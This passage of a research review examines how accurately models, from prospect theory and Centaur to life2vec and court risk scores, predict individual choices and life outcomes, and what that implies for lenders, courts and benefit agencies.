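For lotteries, they used 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for the same 50 lotteries, half with gains and half with losses. The simple guess was each lottery's expected value. To estimate the irreducible error, they used a lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other participants gave to the same lottery. With enough answers per lottery, no formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict better.

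Fudenberg and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two other tasks. In one, people recruited online wrote strings of eight imaginary coin flips that were supposed to look random. People who try this tend to switch between heads and tails too often, so the first seven flips help predict the eighth. The researchers predicted the eighth flip using a model of this mistaken idea of randomness by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos.

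In the other task, people played a game for the first time, choosing one of three moves without knowing their opponent's choice. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players choose the best reply to a mix of these simpler players.

| Task and model | Error of a simple guess | Error of the model | Irreducible error | Completeness |
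|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Eighth imaginary coin flip, Rabin and Vayanos | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| First move in games where no move is always worse than another, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in games where one move is by far the best reply to random play, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

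The first two rows give mean squared errors, and the last two give the share of moves predicted incorrectly. Prospect theory removed 35.38 of the 38.23 units of removable error, so a new formula that used only the prizes and probabilities could hardly improve on it.

The coin-flip model left much more room for improvement. A prediction based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips would have been 59% complete, compared with 14% for the model. But even the best possible prediction would have removed only 2.4% of the squared error, because people imitating a coin are nearly as hard to predict as a coin. Completeness therefore measures how much a theorist could still improve a model, but a lender or a court would also need to know how much error remains.

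### Why a nearly complete model can be wrong about individuals

Prospect theory's average squared error of 68.43 corresponds to a typical error of about 8.3 Swiss francs, compared with 10.2 francs for the expected value and 8.1 for the lookup table. Although prospect theory was 92% complete, its typical error was only 19% smaller than that of the expected value.

Much of the remaining error comes from giving everyone the same prediction. One lottery in the experiment offered a 95% chance of 20 francs. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, reports that participants valued it at 15.16 francs on average, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 20 francs, with a standard deviation of 4.26. Even a formula that predicted the average exactly would be several francs off for many of the 179 participants.

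More information about each person can reduce this error. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries, then fitted prospect theory separately to each group. When they predicted how new participants would value the other 45 lotteries, the error was 57.14, and the irreducible error fell to 55.45. The second test used fewer people and lotteries, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But the error of the simple guess was nearly the same in both, which suggests that a person's earlier answers contain predictive information that the prizes and probabilities don't.

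Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, found a similar benefit with 1,205 people who each made 64 choices between gambles. In one example, five people chose between a 33% chance of $8 and a 25% chance of $10. They split three to two, so a model given only the gambles would be wrong about at least two of them. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a numerical profile of each person, either from the person's other choices or from short written answers about topics that interested them. Models with these profiles consistently predicted choices better than models without them, and even outperformed a standard behavioural model with separate parameters for each person.

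Some of the spread arises because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days, and an experiment that asks each question once can't separate this from stable differences between people. Einsiedler judged theories by how well they reproduced the whole spread of answers to each lottery. By this measure, a single prospect-theory rule for everyone was only 29% complete. Allowing people to have different parameters raised this to 89%. But keeping one rule for everyone and adding a moderate amount of random error to the answers raised it to 71%, and a larger amount raised it to 90%. An agency that wants to predict individuals needs to know which explanation is right, because it can learn a person's stable preferences by collecting more data about them, but it can't learn in advance how their answers will vary at random.

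### Newer analyses and prediction contests

The 92% figure doesn't show whether prospect theory predicted the students' answers or simply had enough adjustable parameters to fit them. Einsiedler tested this on the 25 lotteries that offered gains. She used a cruder simple guess than Fudenberg and colleagues had, halfway between the two prizes, and fitted prospect theory was 97% complete by that measure. When she drew the parameters from a range that earlier studies supported, instead of fitting them to the students' answers, completeness fell to 64%.

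For losses, the fitted theory was 98% complete, but the version with parameters from earlier studies predicted less accurately than guessing the halfway point. Fees and penalties are losses, so a lender should be cautious about using published parameters to predict how borrowers respond to them.

Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, tested flexibility more directly. They generated 100 artificial rules for valuing lotteries, which had to meet only basic conditions, such as that a larger prize never makes a lottery less attractive. They then measured how well each method could fit these rules. Prospect theory with its three parameters for gains had only 12% as much error as the expected value, so it could fit most of the rules well. A two-parameter version had 58% as much. On the students' actual answers, however, the two versions predicted almost equally well. The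 two-parameter version's success is therefore better evidence about how people value lotteries, because it would have failed on many other patterns.

The same study tested language models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given some of the students' average answer to each lottery and wrote a program to predict the other students' answers. Its programs were 99% complete, meaning they achieved 99% of the improvement that a flexible machine-learning model achieved, whether or not it could run code while writing them. Agents using five other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, predicted about as well. The students' answers are public, so the models may have seen them during training.

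The programs that Sonnet 5.5 wrote for the real answers always combined a utility curve with a probability-weighting curve, as prospect theory does. They also returned one value per lottery, so a stronger model could not overcome the limit that comes from treating all 179 students alike.

Contests are a stricter test of models, because entrants have to predict choices in problems whose results they haven't seen. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) reports that a model named BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) won two such international contests. BEAST assumes that people are sensitive to expected values but also imagine how each option might turn out, and that some of this imagining is biased. For example, they may expect the worst outcome, or attend to whether they would win or lose and ignore how much. The model reproduces 14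 well-known departures from expected-value or expected-utility reasoning without using a probability-weighting curve.

Later researchers combined BEAST with machine learning in a hybrid called BEAST-GB, which gives a learning algorithm features drawn from the psychological theory. Marantz and Plonsky found that BEAST-GB predicted choices between lotteries with stated numbers better than OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, even after they had trained GPT-4o on the same kind of choices.

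The ranking of the methods reversed when words replaced the numbers. Marantz and Plonsky used 1,000 choice problems in which a language model had described the lotteries without giving prizes or probabilities. One description presented an option as consistent but unable to offer surprisingly high rewards. After training on 900 of these problems and some numerical ones, GPT-4o predicted the share of people choosing each option with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. It picked the more popular option in about 87% of the test problems. A method that translated the descriptions into BEAST's features had a typical error of about 20 points.

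An error of 10 points is small, because only about 31 people answered each problem and chance alone can move the observed share by 9 points. But GPT-4o predicted the share of a group that would choose an option, not each person's choice. If a model knows that exactly 60% of people will choose option A, its best guess for each person is A, and it will be wrong for 40% of them. A model can therefore win a contest that scores predictions of shares without predicting individual choices well.

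### Language models trained on experiments

Prospect theory and BEAST cover choices between risky options. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model for many kinds of psychological experiment. They collected the results of 160 experiments on memory, learning, gambling, planning and other subjects, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as ordinary text and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, keeps Llama's original parameters unchanged and adds 0.15% as many new ones.

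The main test used the 10% of participants in each experiment whom the researchers had left out of the training. For each choice, a model gave a probability to every available option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 64% for Centaur, about 56% for Llama without the extra training, and about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the comparison.

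Centaur also did better than the alternatives on experiments that differed from those in its training. In one, the researchers replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and in another, participants had three options to explore instead of two. Centaur improved on untrained Llama even in tests of logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately excluded from the training data.

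These results come from people the model had not been trained on, but in the main test Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the experiment before predicting the next one. Binz and colleagues also ran three simulations in which Centaur received only its own earlier choices. In one, it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people. In another, it reproduced the mixture of strategies that different participants used. A model can match a group in this way without accurately simulating any of its members.

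The training data also contain little about who the participants were, which matters for predicting individuals. The researchers want to add facts such as age, personality traits and socioeconomic status so that a later version of the model can learn how people differ. They also acknowledge that the data come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich societies.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy comes from understanding the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text that Centaur received in the four experiments it had predicted best. In one test they removed the instructions, in another they left only the letters of the participants' choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time.

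Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four experiments, whether it had no instructions or false ones. When it had only the letters, it beat them in two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

The test with the false instructions is the weakest part of their case. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, and the text still showed that the participants had not been choosing J every time, so ignoring the instructions led to better predictions. The test with only the letters is harder to rebut, because it removed all information about the participants' situation. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it did make some use of the context.

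If a person tends to repeat answers, a model may reasonably use that tendency to predict their next answer in the same session. The tendency is much less useful for predicting what the person will do under a different rule, such as a new repayment plan.

### Digital twins

Other researchers give a language model detailed information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would. Such a simulation is often called a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of these twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They simulated people from an existing group of Americans who had spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The model received all of a person's answers before it replied on their behalf.

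The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and whether they would share misinformation. In total, 1,784 people took part, and each twin answered the same questions as the person it was modelled on.

Peng and colleagues divided the distance between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get the accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

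| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which could easily be due to chance. It also improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. The square of that correlation is about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

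Suppose that 10% of people would share a certain false article, and that a platform flags the 10% whose twins seem most likely to share it. If the twins' scores correlate at 0.2 with people's underlying tendency to share, and both follow a bell curve, about 17% of the flagged people would share the article. That is better than the 10% expected from flagging people at random, but about 83% of the flags would be wrong.

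The twins were not much better at predicting group averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about as inaccurate as the average answer of ten randomly chosen people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Peng and colleagues found that the twins relied on stereotypes, behaved too rationally, and represented some groups better than others.

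These results seem to conflict with an earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who used two-hour interviews to simulate over 1,000 people. Their simulations reached a "relative accuracy" of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things.

Park and colleagues calculated relative accuracy by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. They did this because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, an accuracy of 72% on questions left out of the twins' data became a relative accuracy of 88%.

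Accuracy can also be high when a simulation knows little about the individual, as the random answers in the table show. So can the correlation that Park and colleagues reported, which was much higher than 0.197. They calculated it across the questions that one person answered, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across the people who answered one question. In an invented example that shows the difference, two people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and both have a twin that gives the average answer to each question.

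| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Each person's twin | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three questions, Ana's answers correlate perfectly with her twin's, and Ben's with his. Both twins are 89% accurate. But the two twins give the same answers, so an agency can't use them to tell that Ana agrees more strongly than Ben with the first statement. To choose between Ana and Ben, it needs the second kind of correlation, measured across people on a single question.

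The questions in the two studies also differed. Peng and colleagues wrote many of theirs for their study, whereas the General Social Survey is well known and a language model may have been trained on its results. They also point out that nobody outside Park's team can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the data are not public. Interviews may therefore reveal more about a person than questionnaires do, but the 85% figure doesn't establish this. Newer language models may also predict people better from the same 500 answers than the 2025 twins did.

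### From lotteries to loans and court dates

None of these studies followed its participants to see who later defaulted on a loan or missed a court date. Laboratory choices would probably be a poor guide to such events, because people knew the exact probabilities in most of the lottery experiments, while a borrower doesn't know the chance of losing a job next year. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists lotteries with unknown probabilities among the problems where economic models predict much less accurately than machine learning, though the same kind of model predicts almost as well when people know the probabilities.

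Defaulting on a loan or missing a court hearing may also not be a choice. A borrower who has lost a job may want to pay but have no money, and a defendant may miss a hearing because the notice went to an old address. Even a perfect model of how these two people value risk would not include the job loss or the old address. The experiments also record an answer within minutes, while a loan can run for years, and the borrower's circumstances and preferences may change in that time.

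Laboratory research is more useful for predicting how a group will respond to a change in the rules. Liang describes work by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues, who trained models on one set of lottery data and tested them on another. Machine-learning models predicted better within a dataset, but economic models predicted better when the new data contained different lotteries. A theory that has captured a general tendency can therefore help an agency design a policy for which it has no data yet.

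For example, a court could offer defendants a 5% chance of $100 for turning up, at an average cost of $5 per attendee. Defendants with the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman found would value the offer at about $10. The theory thus gives the court a reason to try a small lottery before a flat payment of $5. The court would still need to test the lottery on real defendants to see whether attendance rose, because the people who miss hearings may not be the ones who respond to prizes.

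Even a successful trial would not show which defendants were going to miss their hearings. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about shops, where a model might correctly predict that a price cut will raise sales by 5% without being able to predict which customers will buy more.

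## Attempts to predict how people's lives will turn out

In a lottery experiment, researchers can record a person's choice within minutes, but an eviction, a school grade or a death may be years away. To test how well anyone can predict such outcomes, researchers need long records of the same people and many independent attempts at the same task. In 2017 a group of social scientists organised a contest that provided both.

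### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict how families' lives would turn out. The data came from an American study of several thousand children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and, later, the children, and visited homes to test and measure the children. Contestants received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

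In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, and many used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning score for grades was 0.19, so the team's typical error was only 10% smaller than if it had guessed the average for every child.

The low scores matter even more for rare events. Only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. If a model's predicted risks are calibrated, its R² for a yes-or-no outcome equals the average risk it gives people who have the outcome minus the average it gives everyone else. With an R² of 0.05, a calibrated model would have given families who later faced eviction an average risk of about 11%, and the rest about 6%.

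A model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the entries. An expert had chosen the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The 160 entries also resembled one another. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth, so averaging the entries helped little. The entries tended to fail on the same children, those with unusually high or low grades, and on the families who lost their homes. An agency looking for families to help would most want to find those cases.

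### Hundreds of outcomes instead of six

The six outcomes the organisers chose might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often the teenager ate breakfast to the household's income. For each outcome, the researchers' software trained up to 15,160 models by combining 17 kinds of model with different ways of preparing the data and selecting variables. It chose the best model using one set of families and scored it on another, because the top score among thousands of models is partly due to luck.

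The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a model with a single variable to each outcome. The median gain from the full procedure over this model was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² with one variable |
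|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's measured body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 matched the complex model. The complex model scored nearly twice as high as a model using sex alone.

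Most of the predictable outcomes concern things that change slowly, such as a person's body or marriage. Outcomes about only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about only the teenager, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled. Scales that combine several answers were also easier to predict than single answers, because some of the noise cancels out.

Cantrell and colleagues scored close to the winners on the five Challenge outcomes that they also predicted. They used only half of the families and have kept the rest for a final check. They also warn against applying the figures directly to public agencies, which often have records of more people and predict only weeks or months ahead. But agencies usually know less about each person, and their models must work in later years, when conditions may have changed.

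### What the families said

The numbers can't show why the predictions failed. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed Charles, the boy who spent a term playing video games in the basement. They chose many of the families they interviewed because the children had done much better or worse than the best Challenge model predicted. Two people conducted each interview, and the one who led the conversation didn't know the child's grades, so as not to steer the family towards an explanation.

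Like Charles, Bella (a pseudonym) had low grades because of events after the last survey. Her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Lola did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school when she was small, and her grandparents had given her an address that let her attend a better school. The survey could have recorded this help but hadn't. For Hennessey, the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too crude. At 9 she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. The model treated her like every other child who gave that answer and predicted a grade average of 2.71 out of 4, but her actual average was 1.25.

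These explanations came after the fact, and some children whose fathers die go on to do well, so the interviews suggest what the models lacked but don't prove that it would have improved their predictions. The researchers found no short list of missing questions that would have helped with many families, and each family seemed to need different ones.

To benefit from asking more questions about each person, researchers would also need data on many more people. If each of the 12,942 facts had only two possible values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts, a model with one weight for each fact and each pair of facts would have 500,500 weights to estimate from about 2,000 families.

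### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Dutch authorities have records covering the country's whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

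Some teams used national registers of income, jobs, education, housing and family ties, which gave them about 4 million people to train on. Others used a survey with only 987 usable training cases, but it also included questions about people's health, relationships and values, and whether they intended to have children.

Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model finds:

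F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model can't score well by flagging everyone, which makes recall perfect but precision poor, or by flagging only a few certain cases, which makes recall poor.

| | Best model from registers | Best model from survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
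| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

Both winning models were collections of decision trees. Two of the register teams tried methods designed for sequences of events. One used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and the other fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text. Each scored 0.57. The teams submitted their models in 2024, so newer language models might do better.

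Sivak and colleagues report that the winners scored three times as high as a simple model based on facts such as age, partnership and existing children. The simple model's F1 was 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey, but predicting a child for everybody would have scored 0.26 and 0.36. The comparison overstates the winners' advantage because the simple model predicted a child only when the probability exceeded 50%, while the teams could choose the threshold that gave the best F1.

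The more useful comparison is with a model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38% of the entries beat it. Two of the strongest models scored substantially lower when the researchers removed the questions about intentions.

Part of the survey's lead over the registers came from its higher share of new parents, which raises F1. After the researchers matched the shares, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included the registers' 0.59. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. Answers to the right questions from fewer than 1,000 people therefore predicted at least as well as 4 million administrative records.

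### Chance and the ceiling

No model could have predicted every birth, because couples who want a child don't all conceive within three years. Sivak and colleagues estimated this effect by simulation. They built an artificial population from the real ages, partnerships and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey. Everyone in it who had a partner and wanted a child tried continuously, and the simulation randomly determined whether each person conceived in a given month and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. It also added some births from failed contraception.

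The researchers then fitted a model to this population, using the same three facts that had determined everyone's chances, so any remaining errors had to come from chance. On data like the survey, F1 was 0.94 if 1% of births came from failed contraception and 0.86 if 17% did, which is the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

The best survey model scored 0.76, below both figures. To reach the ceiling without losing precision, it would have to identify between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child, up from 66%. Over all rounds of the survey contest, the teams raised this share by 8 percentage points.

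But the gap below the ceiling doesn't show how much better models could do. The simulated people never changed their minds, separated or disagreed with their partners about having a child. Real people do, and much of this is as hard to foresee as the month of conception, so the true ceiling is probably lower. It could also be higher, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may depend on genes or health that researchers could one day measure. The ceiling also assumes knowledge of people's intentions, which the registers don't contain, so an agency that has only such records can't expect to get near it, whatever software it uses.

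### Deaths and diseases

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* that, contrary to the Fragile Families result, highly detailed data make accurate predictions about individuals possible. They turned the Danish registers for 2008 to 2015 into a record for each person, with every salary payment or hospital diagnosis written as a short sentence in an artificial language. They trained a transformer called life2vec on these records, then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 55 would die within the next four years.

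The researchers scored life2vec by the correlation between its yes-or-no predictions and what happened, adjusted for people whose fate they didn't know. On this scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the other methods they tried. For comparison, the imaginary fraud model described earlier, which wrongly accused six honest claimants for every fraudster it found, would score about 0.31 on the unadjusted version of this scale. Life2vec's score is an achievement for a rare event, but far from the certainty that the phrase "accurate individual predictions" suggests.

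The mistakes life2vec made resemble those in the Challenge. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died after the model had rated them among the most likely to live. Two had accidents, one had a heart attack, and two had cancers that would have been hard to foresee from such records. The researchers describe life2vec as a prototype, and the rules for using the Danish data forbid using the model to make automated decisions about individuals.

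In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, using the medical histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The average AUC was 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead, and the predicted rates closely matched the number of cases that occurred. For death the AUC was 0.97, partly because death often follows a serious illness already in the record.

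Shmatko and colleagues also had the model simulate the future of 63,662 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. After 20 years, less than 14% of the model's diagnoses were correct. They write that chance strongly influences the predictions and that a range of futures is possible for any one person.

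As with the imaginary fraud model, precision can be low despite a good AUC. Suppose that 1% of people will develop a disease, that the model's AUC for it is 0.76, and that the scores of those who will and won't get it follow bell curves of equal width. The 5% of people with the highest scores will include about a quarter of the future patients, but 95% of these high scorers will not develop the disease. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) reports the same contrast for a newer model, with an AUC above 0.9 for the next disease but an F1 of only 18% to 20%.

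Medical records also reflect how staff collect them. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M's predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who already had other hospital records. Some of this difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it arises because UK Biobank lacked hospital data for certain people and periods. A benefit agency's model could make the same mistake if previously investigated claimants simply had more information in their files.

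### Where people will be in an hour

The best-known high figure for human predictability comes from mobile phone records, which roughly trace a person's movements by showing which tower handled each call. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues used such records to calculate the highest success rate any method could have in predicting a person's next location.

They first estimated how uncertain the next location is, given the order of the earlier ones. They measured this uncertainty, S, in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. A result in information theory called Fano's inequality then gives the highest possible success rate, Π, for a person who visits N places:

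S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) is the uncertainty, also in bits, about whether a guess with success rate Π will be right. For someone who visits 50 places and has 0.76 bits of uncertainty, Π is 93%. Song and colleagues found about the same figure for most people. According to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the figure hardly changes with how far people travel, once their usual range exceeds 10 kilometres.

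The 93% is an upper limit, and the calculation holds even if no method reaches it. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites later work that lowered the limit to between 81% and 85% by considering only places that a person could reach in time.

A more basic objection is that most of the figure comes from people staying where they are. A prediction that someone at home at 2 a.m. will still be there at 3 a.m. is nearly always right. When *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) counted only movements, the limit fell to about 71%. Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues also found, in *Patterns, entropy, and predictability of human mobility and life* (2012), that knowing someone's routine improved predictions only up to a few hours ahead. Lenders and courts usually need to predict months or years ahead, by which time the routine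 may have changed.

### Whether better data or methods will close the gap

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Challenge's low scores would show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if the models made nearly the best possible use of the data and the data included every relevant fact that someone could have measured. They doubt that the models did so, because 4,242 families are few for 12,942 variables. The interviews with Lola and Hennessey suggest that the data left out relevant facts. The families in the study were also poorer than average, and the children were at a volatile age. Other studies have made better predictions for other groups. One reached an R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their 40s, although it predicted their total income and employment poorly.

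Their objection refutes the strong claim, and Cantrell and colleagues' results support the objection, since some outcomes in the same data were fairly predictable. But it does not refute a weaker claim, which Freiesleben and Zezulka accept, that predictions of individual lives will probably be poor with the data typically available, especially for young and marginalised people. These are often the people agencies make predictions about.

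The Dutch contest is the best evidence on whether more training cases would help. The winning model on the register data improved little after about 100,000 cases. Sivak and colleagues also found that 21% of the people who had a child were missed by all five of the best register models, and that combining models did not improve the predictions.

The evidence on newer methods is more mixed. One of the Dutch entries that scored 0.57 was an adapted version of life2vec, which suggests that life2vec's success in Denmark depended heavily on the outcome it was predicting and the data it used. But Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) improved on older methods in *LifeSentence* by fine-tuning a language model on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for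 a standard method based on decision trees. The gain was much larger when the person's age at the event also had to be predicted, with 35.3% correct compared with 15.0%.

Some of these events follow almost automatically from the last one, as the end of military service follows its start. The test also involves predicting which event comes next, given that one will. An agency has to predict whether a particular event will happen within a fixed period, which may be harder. Even so, the improvement in timing shows that the older methods missed usable information in the records.

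The best reason to expect better predictions is new kinds of information. HealthFormer, the model in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), was trained on only about 15,000 people, but with up to 667 different measurements of each, including blood tests, sleep and gut bacteria. It improved predictions for 27 of 30 disease and death outcomes in other groups of people, and beat established clinical risk scores in every comparison. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, researchers obtained useful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, a source that ordinary surveys don't use. Even one well-chosen measurement can be enough, as when a single blood test predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

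Such information is expensive or intrusive to collect, and much of it would have no bearing on a loan or a benefit claim. Asking people about their plans costs little, and in the Dutch survey their answers helped prediction more than anything else. A reviewer could also ask a claimant about their plans. But the respondents had nothing to gain by misstating whether they wanted children, while nearly every loan applicant will say that they expect to repay.

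## How accurate risk scores are compared with human judgement

A weak prediction can still be worth using if the person who would otherwise decide predicts even less accurately. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people and statistical formulas used the same information to predict the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The people did not do better than the formulas in any of the studies.

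### People against formulas since 1954

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts informally, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an explicit procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can use the same information, including an interviewer's ratings. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always as good as or better than the clinical one.

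Formulas are, on average, only modestly more accurate than human judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found that statistical methods were only somewhat more accurate.

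In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended Meehl's comparison to studies in which the person had information the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no evidence that the person predicted better. Later reviewers concluded that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. An agency could therefore ask staff to interview claimants and record ratings, then use a formula to combine the ratings. But a formula can only give weight to facts that appeared in past cases, so it would still miss a rare fact that decides a case, like the amputee's missing foot.

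Research on judges suggests how people go wrong when they combine information about a case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on risk assessment in criminal courts. In a 1975 study, judges said they considered many things when setting bail, including the charges, the defendant's criminal history and local ties, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Simple rules can be accurate, and many risk scores are simple too, but a statistician chooses the weights in a score by checking them against outcomes.

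### How well the scores in use perform

Few criminal courts use anything resembling modern AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment tools rely on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors, using weights rounded to whole numbers so that staff can score it easily. They found only one tool in use with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex models have had mixed success in simulations, perhaps because courts usually record only a few simple facts about each person.

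A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In the studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a court date if released, and that a court detains the 200 with the highest scores. If the scores of those who would miss court and those who would appear follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply roughly the following results.

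| AUC | Detained, would have missed court | Detained, would have attended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.64 | 65 | 135 |
| 0.73 | 85 | 115 |
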